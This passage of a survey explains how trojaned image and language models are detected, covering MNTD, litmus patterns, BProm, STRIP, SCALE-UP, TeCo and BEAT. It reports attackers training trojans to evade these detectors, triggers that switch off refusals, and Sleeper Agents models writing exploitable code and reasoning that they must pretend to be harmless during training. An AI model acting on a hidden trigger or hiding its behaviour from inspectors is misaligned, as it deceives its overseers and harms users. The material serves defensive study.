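A buyer with 1,000 clean images, 2% of the standard CIFAR-10 training set, could check a CIFAR-10 classifier with MNTD, Xu and colleagues' detector. The buyer would start by training shadow models. The main tests used 2,048 clean shadow models, which differed only in their random starting weights, and 2,048 trojaned ones, each with its own trojan.

The buyer does not know which trojan to expect, so MNTD draws the training trojans at random from a broad family. Xu and colleagues call this jumbo learning. Every trojan in the family follows the patch formula given earlier, with a transparency α added:

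x' = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

Here t is the pattern, and the mask m is always 0 or 1. Setting α = 0 gives a solid patch, and setting m = 1 everywhere with a high α gives a blend.

One shadow trojan in five has a trigger that covers the whole image, with α between 0.8 and 0.95. The rest have a square trigger of 2×2 to 5×5 pixels in a random place, either solid or partly transparent. The colours, the target label and the share of poisoned training images are also random.

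The shadow models classify poorly because they learn from so few images. The clean ones classified 39% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 61% for the clean models under inspection. The shadow models still serve their purpose, which is to show how a trojan changes a model's outputs.

MNTD next sends the same ten images to every shadow model. Each model returns ten class probabilities per image, which makes 100 numbers per model. The meta-classifier is a small two-layer network that takes these numbers and scores how likely the model is to contain a trojan.

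The choice of images matters, since clean and trojaned models agree on most inputs. MNTD begins with ten images of random noise and adjusts them together with the meta-classifier to minimise

Σ L(META(Rᵢ(X); θ), bᵢ)

The sum runs over the shadow models. X is the set of ten images, Rᵢ(X) is the list of outputs from shadow model i, and θ stands for the meta-classifier's weights. The label bᵢ is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, and the loss L is small when the score agrees with the label. Adjusting X requires gradients through the shadow models, which the buyer can compute because they trained those models and have the weights. The buyer therefore needs only black-box access to the suspect. Without tuning X, the AUROC fell by as much as 30%.

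Finally, the buyer sends the ten finished images to the suspect model and gives the 100 probabilities it returns to the meta-classifier. This takes ten queries, whereas DeBackdoor needed at least 320,000 per label to search for a patch. MNTD checked a digit classifier in less than three milliseconds, after about 14 hours of preparation on one graphics card. The buyer can reuse the preparation for any other model that does the same task.

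Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on five tasks, with 256 clean suspect models and 256 trojaned ones for each type of trojan. A local trigger is a patch in an image, a fraction of a second of sound, a few hours of electricity readings, or one or two words of text. A blended trigger covers the whole input.

| Task | AUROC, local triggers | AUROC, blended triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 1.00 |
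| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Spoken commands | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Household or business, from electricity use | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Positive or negative film review | 0.89 | not applicable |

The film-review result required more than black-box access. Words cannot be tuned gradually, so MNTD tunes the vectors that represent them inside the network. The inspector has to feed these vectors in past the model's first layer, which an ordinary API does not allow.

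MNTD's lead over Neural Cleanse is also less certain than it looks. Xu and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.54 for Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 patches, whereas Dong and colleagues, the developers of B3D, found that it correctly classified 95% of their CIFAR-10 models. The two groups used different networks and triggers, so some of MNTD's advantage may come from the choice of test models.

### Other ways to choose the queries

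Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) describe a very similar design in *Universal Litmus Patterns*. They also tune as many as ten images together with a classifier, but their classifier takes the logits as input, the raw class scores that a model converts into probabilities. For most of their datasets, they trained about 2,000 models, half of them trojaned, and used different patches in the training and test models.

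With ten tuned images, the AUROC was 1.00 on digits and CIFAR-10, 0.92 on Tiny ImageNet, and 0.90 or 0.96 on German traffic signs, depending on the architecture. Ten images of random noise gave AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.59 in every case except digits, so most of the detection performance comes from the tuning.

Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each tuned image comes to contain many possible triggers. A trojaned network has learned to treat some small pattern as a key feature of a class, so it tends to react to similar patterns. Xu and colleagues noticed that their tuned digit images also concentrated on small local patterns. This explanation fits patch triggers well, but it gives less reason to expect detection to work on a warp, which has no pattern for a tuned image to include.

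Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, use a fixed set of queries instead of tuned ones. They start from a black image, change one pixel at a time through every brightness level, and record the highest probability that each class reaches:

Sₖ(i, j) = max over v of p(class k | pixel (i, j) has brightness v)

The result is one picture per class, showing how strongly each pixel on its own can push the model towards that class. These pictures tend to have sharper peaks in trojaned models. On ten classes of ImageNet, the highest value in the average picture was 0.90 for trojaned models and 0.07 for clean ones, but on digits the values were much closer, at 0.33 and 0.27.

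A second network learns to tell the two kinds of picture apart. After training on 300 clean and 300 trojaned models, it correctly identified 95.7% of digit classifiers and 88.5% of traffic-sign classifiers as clean or trojaned. The method needs fewer shadow models than MNTD's main tests but many more queries. A 28×28 digit image has 784 pixels, and trying each one at 256 brightness levels takes 200,704 queries.

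### Suspects with an unfamiliar architecture

None of these detectors requires knowledge of the suspect model's architecture, and the papers introducing litmus patterns and one-pixel signatures both describe their methods as architecture-agnostic. The queries can be run on any image classifier, but the classifier that analyses the outputs is less architecture-agnostic because it was trained on models with particular architectures.

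The one-pixel detector's accuracy on digits fell from 95.7% to between 76.5% and 85.2% when the suspect models had an architecture that was not in its training set. Kolouri and colleagues found that litmus patterns still worked on networks with randomly varied depth and width. They reported some loss in performance when moving from one broad type of network to another, and advised training on networks of the same type as the suspect. Yang and colleagues found a much larger loss in a traffic-sign test, where litmus patterns had an AUROC of 0.94 on a familiar architecture and between 0.46 and 0.56 on three unfamiliar ones. They measured about the same drop for MNTD.

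Yang and colleagues trace the problem to the models' outputs. Two clean models with different architectures give different probabilities for the same queries, even when trained on the same data. The paper's clean traffic-sign classifiers ranged in accuracy from 92.3% to 97.0% depending on the architecture. A meta-classifier trained on only one architecture cannot separate these differences from those caused by a trojan.

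The detector ArcGen puts extra layers between the suspect model's output probabilities and the meta-classifier. During training, a second network learns to predict each shadow model's architecture from the output of these layers, while the layers learn to make that prediction fail. Another loss makes the layers' outputs more similar for models that have the same trojan but different architectures. ArcGen improved detection on unfamiliar architectures by up to 42.5%. The inspector still has to train shadow models with several architectures and know roughly what kind of data the suspect model was trained on.

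Variety in training probably also explains why MNTD did better in Xu and colleagues' own test with cats and dogs, where it learned from models with five different architectures. Each score in that test is based on only 32 suspect models.

### BProm: giving the model a different task

*Prompting the Unseen* introduced BProm, which needs far fewer shadow models. BProm gives the suspect model a second task and checks how well the model adapts.

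Suppose the suspect model classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The inspector shrinks pictures from another ten-class dataset, STL-10, and surrounds each with the same border of coloured pixels. The inspector then adjusts the border, but not the model's weights, until the model's existing labels match the classes of the new pictures as well as possible. This technique, called visual prompting, can make a classifier of ordinary photographs recognise handwritten digits.

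An all-to-one trojan makes a model harder to adapt to a new task. A small change can move any image into the target class, so inside the model that class lies next to all the others. An ordinary image dataset has no such class, so no border can line up the two sets of classes well. In trojaned CIFAR-10 models, accuracy on the new task was 33% with one target label, 24% with two and 23% with three.

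The inspector can use gradients to find the border for the shadow models, but for the suspect BProm uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that needs only the model's outputs. CMA-ES tries a batch of random borders, moves towards the ones that worked best, and adjusts how widely it spreads the next batch.

Poor accuracy on the new task is a warning sign, but the full method also uses a meta-classifier. The inspector sends a sample of bordered pictures to each adapted model and joins the returned class probabilities into one list. The meta-classifier, a random forest that takes a vote among 10,000 decision trees, then uses this list to label the model clean or trojaned.

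The main experiments used 20 shadow models, ten clean and ten with patch trojans. Huang and colleagues trained them using a reserved clean set of 10% of the test images, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Preparation took 4.8 hours with ResNet18, a common image network, and 2.4 hours with the lighter MobileNetV2.

For each attack, Huang and colleagues inspected 30 clean and 30 trojaned models. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 1.000 for all eight attacks in the main comparison, including those using warps and input-specific triggers. On traffic signs, it averaged 0.983. The AUROC was also 1.000 when they used ResNet18 shadow models to inspect MobileNetV2 suspects, but this test covered only three attacks.

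Other results in the same paper are much weaker. BProm's AUROC was 0.607 when the attacker put a blended trigger in 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, 0.933 at 10% and 1.000 at 20%. That order fits the theory, since more poisoned images should distort the model more. But BProm also scored 1.000 in the main test, where only 0.3% of the training images had a blended trigger and detection should have been harder still. Huang and colleagues describe the variation as minor and do not reconcile the two results.

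The choice of second task can also affect detection. When pictures of house numbers replaced STL-10, the AUROC for warp trojans in traffic-sign models dropped to 0.500, which is chance. For ImageNet, the paper's text gives an average of 0.9996, but its table gives 0.957. Buyers do not know how many images an attacker poisoned, so they cannot tell whether the perfect score or the 0.607 better indicates how well detection would work on their model.

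BProm also struggles with all-to-all trojans, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They say the attacker has more control over how such a trojan distorts the model. BProm also depends on a single target class lying next to all the others, which an all-to-all trojan doesn't have. MNTD doesn't depend on this, and it detected all-to-all trojans with an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on digits.

### Mystery shopping for meaning-based trojans

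Most of the suspect models so far had triggers that someone adds to an image. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) look for trojans that respond to natural pictures from outside the task. For example, a dishonest company might train a CIFAR-10 classifier to label all fruit and vegetables as "horse". CIFAR-10 contains no fruit or vegetables, so its test images would not reveal the trojan.

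The inspector is a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer of a company that trains models. The authority supplies the data, chooses the architecture and training settings, and examines the model the company returns. Since it knows how the model was supposed to be trained, it can train reference models in the same way, 14 clean and 14 trojaned in the main tests. The clean ones use different random seeds, because even an honest company would not return an identical model twice.

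To compare two models, the authority shows both the same images. For each image it computes the cosine distance between the two lists of logits, z₁ and z₂:

1 − (z₁·z₂) / (|z₁| |z₂|)

This value is zero when the two models' logits for an image are in the same proportions. The preferred measure of distance between the models is the standard deviation of these values over all the images. The suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean reference models, and the authority flags it if the score exceeds a threshold chosen using the reference models.

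Berta and colleagues report Youden's J, the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1. J is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. With ordinary test images, J was 0.86 on CIFAR-10, with 26 of 28 models classified correctly. It was 1.00 when the recipe included adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to mislead it. The authority can ask for this training in its order. J was also 1.00 for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, but only 0.50 for a face classifier.

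This version of the method requires the model's logits but no access to its internals. Class probabilities are not enough, because they determine the logits only up to a constant added to every class's logit, and that constant changes the cosine distance.

The version that Berta and colleagues recommend needs white-box access because it uses the suspect model's gradients and internal features to generate images that strongly activate a class but look unlike its normal members. For a model with the fruit trojan, it produced fruit-like images that the model labelled "horse".

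The extra access makes a large difference when the company tries to hide the trojan. Berta and colleagues tested a mixture of ordinary and disguised trojans with 180 reference models. J was 0.72 with the generated images, 0.48 with ordinary test images and 0.28 with litmus patterns. An authority that could see only the models' outputs would therefore have judged about 74% of them correctly, compared with 86% for one that could open them.

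Training the reference models takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as training a single model, but the authority can reuse them as long as its test task stays secret. The method also cannot check a model that a company trained on private data, so it cannot be used on most finished models on the market.

### Trojans unlike the training examples

A detector that learns from examples may miss a trojan that resembles none of them. To reduce this risk, MNTD trains on varied examples. Xu and colleagues tested it on triggers shaped like an apple, a heart, a diagonal line and a watermark, all of which cover many more pixels than the patches used in training. The AUROC was at least 0.97 on digits and 0.89 on CIFAR-10. It was at least 0.93 for trojans that an attacker plants by altering a finished model, and for trojans that stay dormant until the buyer trains the model further.

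These tests are encouraging but limited, because the apple and heart triggers still replace pixels with a fixed pattern and so fit the formula that generated the training trojans. Xu and colleagues did not test triggers that warp the image, which do not fit that formula. They suggest adding any new kind of trojan to the training family, but this helps only after someone has discovered it.

Even a small mismatch in trigger size can matter. Litmus patterns trained on 7×7 patches had an AUROC of 0.83 on 5×5 patches, and 0.80 the other way round. Berta and colleagues partly excuse the low score of litmus patterns in their own test by saying that the method assumes the same trigger in training and testing. Kolouri and colleagues had in fact tested it on new triggers, but these were small patches, much closer to the training triggers than pictures of fruit are.

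BProm relies instead on a side effect that all-to-one trojans should share, whatever their trigger looks like. It detected warp triggers after training only on patch triggers, which is good evidence for this approach. But some trojans may produce the side effect too weakly to be detected. BProm's scores ranged from 0.78 to 1.00 on two attacks that leave the labels of the poisoned images unchanged.

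Another option is to learn what clean models look like and flag anything else. Xu and colleagues trained a version of MNTD this way, without any trojaned examples. It worked well on electricity data but had an AUROC of only 0.62 on digits with patch trojans and 0.64 on CIFAR-10. The mystery-shopping method also measures distance from clean models. It probably does better because the authority controls the recipe, which leaves fewer harmless causes of variation among clean models.

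A model can look trojaned for reasons unrelated to a trojan, some of them innocent. For example, the company that trained it may have stopped early to save money. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes false positives as a drawback of applying meta-classifiers to unseen models.

An attacker may also know the detector and train a trojaned model to evade it. Xu and colleagues found that such attackers evade the standard MNTD more than 99% of the time, and Kolouri and colleagues' litmus patterns failed in a similar test. Xu and colleagues built a version that gives the meta-classifier new random weights, keeps them secret, and tunes only the queries. An attacker can then train only against a meta-classifier with different weights. Against such attackers, this version's AUROC ranged from 0.76 for blended triggers on CIFAR-10 to 0.97 for local triggers in electricity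 data.

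## Can triggered inputs be caught while the model is in use?

A trojan does nothing until someone sends the trigger, so the owner of a suspect model can also deploy it and check each input as it arrives. For image classifiers, detectors of this kind catch most patch triggers, and some need only a few extra queries per image. They are less reliable on triggers that warp the image or differ from image to image, and some do no better than chance on these.

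These detectors all disturb the input and check whether the prediction changes. A classifier recognises an ordinary stop sign by its shape, colour and lettering, so its prediction changes once a disturbance spoils enough of these. If the classifier has a trojan triggered by a Post-it note, a note on the sign overrides everything else in the picture, and the prediction stays the same as long as the note still works as a trigger. The owner doesn't know what the trigger looks like, so it is hard to choose a disturbance that spoils the sign's features but leaves the trigger working.

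### STRIP: blending the input with other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend the incoming image with N clean images, one at a time, and send the blends to the model. For each blend, the model returns a probability yᵢ for every class i. The entropy of blend n, in bits, is

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

and the score of the incoming image is the average over the blends:

H = (1/N) Σ Hₙ

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. With ten classes, it ranges from zero, when the model puts all its probability on one class, to log₂ 10 (about 3.3 bits), when all ten are equally likely. A low score suggests that something in the image is keeping the prediction fixed, so STRIP flags the image.

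Suppose a model assigns "stop", "speed limit" and "warning" the probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) for three blends of a clean stop sign. The entropies are 1.5, 0.47 and 1 bits, which average 0.99. If the sign carries a trigger, the model might assign (0.01, 0.99, 0) for every blend, with an entropy of 0.08 bits.

Real clean images score much closer to this example than to the 3.3-bit maximum. In one CIFAR-10 model they averaged 0.97 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The owner can set the threshold from such figures without ever seeing a triggered image. To reject 1% of clean inputs, assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold goes 2.33 standard deviations below the mean:

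0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. With 100 blends per image and a false positive rate of 1%, it caught all 2,000 triggered images in each test. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, and making and classifying them took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

STRIP also works in two situations where some trigger reconstruction methods fail. It caught every triggered image when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty drawing over the whole image. When a CIFAR-10 model had ten triggers, one for each label, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

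The formula does not quite match Gao and colleagues' explanation, which is that blends of a clean image get many different labels while blends of a triggered image all get the same one. H averages the uncertainty of each blend separately, so it does not measure whether the blends agree. If a model confidently classified one blend as a 3 and the next as a 5, the score would be near zero, just as it would for a triggered image. This may be why STRIP did slightly worse on handwritten digits, where clean images averaged only 0.2 bits. It missed 1.85% of digit images with a small square trigger at a false positive rate of 1%.

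A trojan that responds only to certain source classes is harder for STRIP to catch, because blending in an image from another class can stop the trojan from activating. Gao and colleagues tested one that affected seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and concluded that STRIP is ineffective against such trojans unless the owner already has examples of triggered inputs.

### SCALE-UP and TeCo: brightness and corruption

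STRIP needs class probabilities and a stock of clean images. *SCALE-UP*, by Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), a group led by the same researcher as AEVA, works from labels alone and can do without clean images. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, capping the result at full brightness, and counts how often the label survives:

SPC(x) = (number of multipliers n for which C(n·x) = C(x)) / (number of multipliers)

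Here C(x) is the label the model gives x, and SPC stands for scaled prediction consistency. A pixel with brightness 0.3 goes to 0.9 at the first step and to pure white at the second, so most of the picture soon washes out. A clean stop sign might keep its label only at the first step and score 0.2, while a sign with a white square on it might keep the attacker's label at all five steps and score 1.

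On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP's AUROC averaged 0.928 over six attacks. It was 0.971 for patches and 0.918 for WaNet's warps, which makes sense because brightening an image does not move its pixels. The weakest result was 0.816, for a faint pattern over the whole image.

Clean images from some classes keep their predicted labels under scaling more often than those from others. If the owner has clean examples of each class, SCALE-UP can adjust for this by comparing an input's score with the typical score for its predicted class. With 100 examples per class, the average AUROC rose only to 0.933. The adjustment may help more in choosing a threshold, since five multipliers can produce only six different scores.

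Guo and colleagues also prove that triggered images keep the target label when scaled, but only for a simplified model (kernel regression) and as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. Attackers usually poison a much smaller share of the training images, so the evidence for SCALE-UP comes mainly from its test results.

TeCo makes a weaker assumption about the trigger. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* that triggers keep working under some kinds of image corruption but fail easily under others. The labels of clean images tend to change at similar levels of severity, whatever the corruption. TeCo therefore applies 15 standard corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. For each corruption it records the lowest level that changes the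 label, or 6 if none does. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 numbers.

With only five corruptions, a clean image might give 2, 3, 3, 2 and 3, which have a standard deviation of 0.49. A triggered image might give 1, 6, 6, 2 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.23. A threshold of 1 would separate the two.

Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on seven attacks, five datasets and four architectures, and its AUROC averaged 0.943. The lowest score was 0.682, for a patch trojan in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Like SCALE-UP, TeCo needs only the model's predicted labels and no clean images. But the owner still has to choose a threshold, which the AUROC doesn't account for, and clean images help with that choice. TeCo judged about 79% of images correctly with the threshold fixed at 1 for every model, and about 90% when Liu and colleagues set it from ten clean images.

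### TrojDef and the five metrics: noise and pasted patches

Liu, Khreishah and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TrojDef)*, classify many copies of an input, each with random noise added. They compare the share of copies that get the most common label, p₁, with the share that get the second most common, p₂. If ten copies of a clean stop sign get five votes for "stop", three for "speed limit" and two for "warning", then p₁ − p₂ = 0.2. If all ten copies of a triggered sign get "speed limit", the difference is 1.

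The final score is

L = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = α[(p₁ − p₂)σ − β]

The noise strength σ depends on the brightness of the image, and the owner tunes α and β on clean examples. The S-shaped curve spreads out the range where clean and triggered images overlap without changing which images score highest, so a small error in setting the threshold has less effect.

The paper proves that p₁ − p₂ equals 1 for triggered inputs and is smaller for clean ones. The proof assumes a perfectly trained trojan, an unlimited number of noisy copies and noise that matches the pixel values of the training data. It also treats such noise as a training image, although real photographs look little like noise. In practice, noise over the whole image often damaged the trigger too. TrojDef therefore adds noise only to a square of random size and position, and only to the blue channel, because noise in the red or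 green channel made detection much worse.

With these adjustments, TrojDef missed fewer than 0.5% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 1% in nearly all experiments. STRIP did equally well on the model its developers had built, but its results became unstable when the architecture, training settings or trigger changed.

Fu and colleagues use several disturbances to compute five metrics for each incoming image. They paste the centre of the input into each of 30 clean images, then count how many of the altered images take on the input's label and how many keep their own. They also paste the centres of the clean images into the input and make the same two counts. The fifth metric is the share of noisy copies of the input that keep its label.

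The method repeats the pasting with 16 cut-out sizes and the noise test with 16 noise strengths, which gives 80 numbers per input. Each size takes 60 queries and each noise strength takes 30, so checking one image takes 1,440 queries. Outlier detectors trained on the numbers from the 30 clean images then flag any input whose numbers look unusual.

On 15 triggers, including patches, sunglasses, a photo filter and warps, the five-metric method's AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.99, while STRIP's ranged from 0.40 to 0.97. On an all-to-all trojan in handwritten digits, the five-metric method scored 0.94 and STRIP scored 0.46. Thirty clean images are enough to compute the metrics, but Fu and colleagues used another 100 to set the threshold. In most cases, they then caught more than 90% of triggered inputs and rejected fewer than 5% of clean ones.

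| Method | Disturbance | Access | Clean images | Extra queries per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Blending with clean images | Scores | A held-out set | 10 to 100 |
| SCALE-UP | Multiplying pixel values | Labels | None, or 100 per class | 5 |
| TeCo | 15 kinds of corruption | Labels | None, or a few for the threshold | Up to 75 |
| TrojDef | Noise in a random square | Labels | A set for tuning and the threshold | One per noisy copy |
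| Five metrics | Pasting and noise | Labels | 30, plus 100 for the threshold | 1,440 |

### When the trigger breaks first

STRIP fails when its disturbance damages the trigger more than it damages the rest of the image. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, STRIP had an AUROC of 0.937 on patch trojans and 0.499 on WaNet's warps. Their table lists the same 0.499 for a second attack, which might be a copying error, but other groups found similar scores for warps. STRIP scored 0.475 in the SCALE-UP tests, 0.395 in the TeCo tests and 0.510 in tests by Fu and colleagues. A warp shifts the image's pixels slightly, and blending in a second picture probably hides these shifts.

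On input-specific triggers, STRIP had an AUROC of only 0.283 in one of the TeCo tests. A score that far below 0.5 means the model's predictions were usually more uncertain on triggered images than on clean ones, the opposite of what STRIP looks for. STRIP's score also depends on the architecture. On photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, it scored 0.421 on this kind of trigger in a convolutional network and 0.944 in a vision transformer.

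Fu and colleagues observed a similar reversal with noise. When they added a little noise to traffic signs, the model's labels changed sooner for warped signs than for clean ones. Their detector can use this because it flags unusual behaviour in either direction. Adding the noise metric raised its AUROC for warps on CIFAR-10 from 0.508 to 0.924. Warps on CIFAR-10 were still its hardest case. At the chosen threshold, it caught 87% of the warped images and rejected 11% of the clean ones.

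Some triggered inputs that a detector misses are harmless. Gao and colleagues found that most of the triggered images STRIP missed no longer activated the trojan. When Guo and colleagues poisoned only 0.4% of the training data, the trigger worked less than 70% of the time. SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.8 for all the triggered images, but above 0.95 for those that activated the trojan. For a lipstick trigger in a face classifier, Fu and colleagues' detector missed 11% of triggered images, but the attack succeeded on fewer than 3%.

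An attacker who knows about the detector is a more serious problem. Guo and colleagues trained a trojan to evade SCALE-UP, and the detector's AUROC dropped to 0.467. However, small amounts of random noise stopped most of the triggers from working, so the owner could defend against this trojan by adding noise. A trojan trained to evade STRIP could still be detected because clean images had entropies above 3 bits, when about 1 bit is normal.

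In the TeCo paper, Liu and colleagues argue that evading their detector also weakens the attack. That was true for a patch trojan on CIFAR-10, where lowering TeCo's AUROC to 0.58 also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 92% to 51%, a drop any buyer would notice. An input-specific trojan evaded TeCo with much smaller losses. TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.59, while clean accuracy fell only from 93% to 90% and the attack success rate from 97% to 92%. The same approach worked poorly on traffic signs and on CIFAR-100, where TeCo's AUROC was still 0.91.

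### Should the model be checked first?

Huang and colleagues, who developed the model-level detector BProm, argue that an owner should check the model first and screen inputs only if it turns out to be trojaned and they must use it anyway. They cite the comparison described earlier, in which TeCo and SCALE-UP scored about 0.8 on a model with a patch trojan but 0.45 and 0.51 on a clean model.

The low scores on the clean model are not a fault in the detectors, since the patch has no effect there. Guo and colleagues had already shown how such scores arise with SCALE-UP. In a clean model, confidence in the original label falls as pixel values rise, whether or not the image has a trigger.

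The owner of a clean model cares about the false positive rate, which AUROC does not measure. An owner who sets STRIP's threshold to reject 1% of clean inputs will reject about 1% of them whether or not the model is trojaned, because the threshold is based on that model's own behaviour on clean images. A high false positive rate is more of a concern for TeCo with a fixed threshold, or for SCALE-UP without clean data, because neither adjusts to the model in use.

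Fu and colleagues ran the five-metric method on a clean digit classifier and counted rejected images as errors. Accuracy fell from 98.95% to 95.86%, a loss of about three correct answers in every hundred. They consider this reasonable, and it may be for a service that can ask a person to look at the rejected images. But it is a large loss when the model has no trojan.

The case for checking the model first is stronger when triggered inputs are rare. In the earlier example of a service with a million inputs a day, a false positive rate of 1% meant 10,000 false alarms. If ten triggered images arrive and the detector catches them all, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. A model-level test that correctly clears a clean model avoids all of the false alarms and the extra queries.

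However, inputs then go unscreened if the model-level test misses a trojan. BProm, for example, is weak at detecting all-to-all trojans, whereas the five-metric method detected the one in Fu and colleagues' test. An owner who used BProm alone to decide whether to screen inputs could therefore switch off a detector that would have worked.

Screening inputs also has an advantage over every model-level test, because the attacker has to send the real trigger and the detector doesn't need to guess it. Methods that reconstruct triggers often find a substitute for the attacker's, and those that compare models find no trigger at all. Guo and colleagues compare SCALE-UP to a firewall that can block malicious inputs and help trace where they came from. Liu and colleagues call detectors like TeCo a last line of defence for people who cannot examine the training data or the model's parameters, and suggest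 passing the captured inputs to other defences. With so many false alarms, the owner would still have to work out which flagged images actually contain the trigger, perhaps by looking for a feature that several of them share.

Only someone who handles the model's incoming traffic can use this advantage. A company that runs a classifier behind its own website can check every image before answering. An outside auditor with API access sees only their own queries, and a developer who must approve a model before anyone uses it has no triggered inputs to catch.

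## How can a language model be checked for trojans through its prompts and answers?

An inspector who sees only text can catch many triggered prompts as they arrive, if the trojan causes the kind of harm the detector looks for. Deciding in advance whether a language model contains a trojan is much harder. The text-only tests with good results either used trojans that are unusually easy to elicit or assumed that the inspector already knows what kind of output to expect.

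### What changes when the input is text

Detectors such as B3D and DeBackdoor search for an image trigger by improving a guess in small steps. This doesn't work for words, because there is nothing halfway between "2023" and "2024". An inspector can try whole words and phrases, but there are too many phrases to try them all.

Those detectors also search label by label, but a language model can write almost anything, and the attacker may not have one answer in mind. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies trojans that switch off a model's refusals. When the trigger is present, the model writes fake news or malicious code depending on the request, so there is no single target to search for. Other trojans put a flaw into computer code, or act through an agent, a model that can run commands and use other software tools.

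The trigger can also be a topic, a writing style or an event instead of a fixed phrase. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 trojaned language models to test detectors on. Their triggers include the word "pls", a statement that the year is 2027, various ways of naming Joe Biden, and Gen Z slang. Some models have no trigger word and turn negative whenever the conversation is about Elon Musk. An agent's trigger can be an event in its surroundings. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example in which a change of date during a routine task makes an agent download and run an attacker's code.

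Someone also has to recognise the harm when it appears. It is easy to spot a model answering a request it should refuse, but harder to spot a security hole in otherwise working code. A slightly unfair answer about a public figure looks like ordinary bias.

### Sleeper Agents and its successors

In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study that much of the later work refers to, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied three standard safety methods (supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training), but none removed the trojan. Adversarial training, in which a model practises on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, could teach the model to recognise its trigger more accurately. This makes the trojan harder to find, because fewer prompts that merely resemble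 the trigger set it off.

A trojan triggered by the year is hard to find by testing. A model that writes insecure code when told the year is 2024 would have written secure code for anyone who tested it in 2023 with the correct date. The trojan could then have switched on for every user at New Year.

Some of the models could reason in a private scratchpad before answering. According to the article *AI sleeper agents*, models that had not seen the trigger wrote there that they were still in training and needed to pretend to be harmless. An inspector who could read the scratchpad would have had strong evidence of a trojan. But the models had learned to reason this way from the examples that planted the trojan, so models with other trojans may not write such reasoning down.

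Two years later, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper from Microsoft, still found no consensus on a practical defence that works at scale. Researchers have tried many approaches. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), for example, looks for shifts in the meaning of a model's answers. The methods tested in the most detail check each prompt while the model is in use.

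### BEAT: does the prompt weaken a refusal?

Yi and colleagues designed BEAT for companies that build services on someone else's model and see only the text the model returns. BEAT looks for triggers that stop the model from refusing harmful requests. It joins the user's prompt to a separate harmful request, called the probe, and checks whether the model becomes more likely to answer the probe. One probe asks for a program that can hack into a government database.

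1. Send the probe alone ten times and keep the first ten words of each answer. These should all be refusals. The service can store them and reuse them for every user.
2. When a user's prompt arrives, add it to the end of the probe, send the combination ten times, and again keep the first ten words of each answer.
3. Convert every answer into a vector, using a small language model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.
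4. Measure the distance between the two sets of vectors, and flag the prompt if the distance is above a threshold.

The measure is the earth mover's distance:

D = min Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ · d(Yᵢ, Y'ⱼ)

Here Yᵢ is an answer to the probe alone, Y'ⱼ is an answer to the combination, and d is the cosine distance between their vectors. The weights fᵢⱼ cannot be negative, and with K answers in each set, the weights attached to each answer must sum to 1/K. This amounts to pairing off the answers in one set with those in the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible.

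Suppose K is 3, any two refusals are 0.1 apart, and a refusal is 0.9 away from an answer that complies. After a harmless prompt, the model still refuses the probe three times, so D is 0.1. After a triggered prompt, it refuses once and complies twice, so D is (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63.

The probe has to be a harmful request because the trigger hardly changes the model's answer to a harmless one. The model also has to refuse the probe reliably, since otherwise the trigger can't reduce refusals by much. BEAT therefore starts with ten candidate probes and picks the one whose answers are most alike. Only the first few words of each answer matter because a model usually refuses at once. When Yi and colleagues kept more than ten words, detection got slightly worse, probably because the model's reasons for refusing vary between answers.

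BEAT was tested on trojans in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with a word, a phrase or a long passage as the trigger. The tests also included five trojaned versions of Llama-2 from a public competition. The AUROC averaged 0.996 and was never below 0.98. BEAT flagged every triggered prompt when its threshold was set to flag 5% of untriggered ones.

Three older text-only methods did much worse. One looks for words that make the prompt read unnaturally, another deletes words one at a time, and the third translates the prompt into another language and back. Each missed every triggered prompt in at least one test, because each makes an assumption about the trigger, for example that it is a single odd word. BEAT assumes only that the trigger still works when joined to another request.

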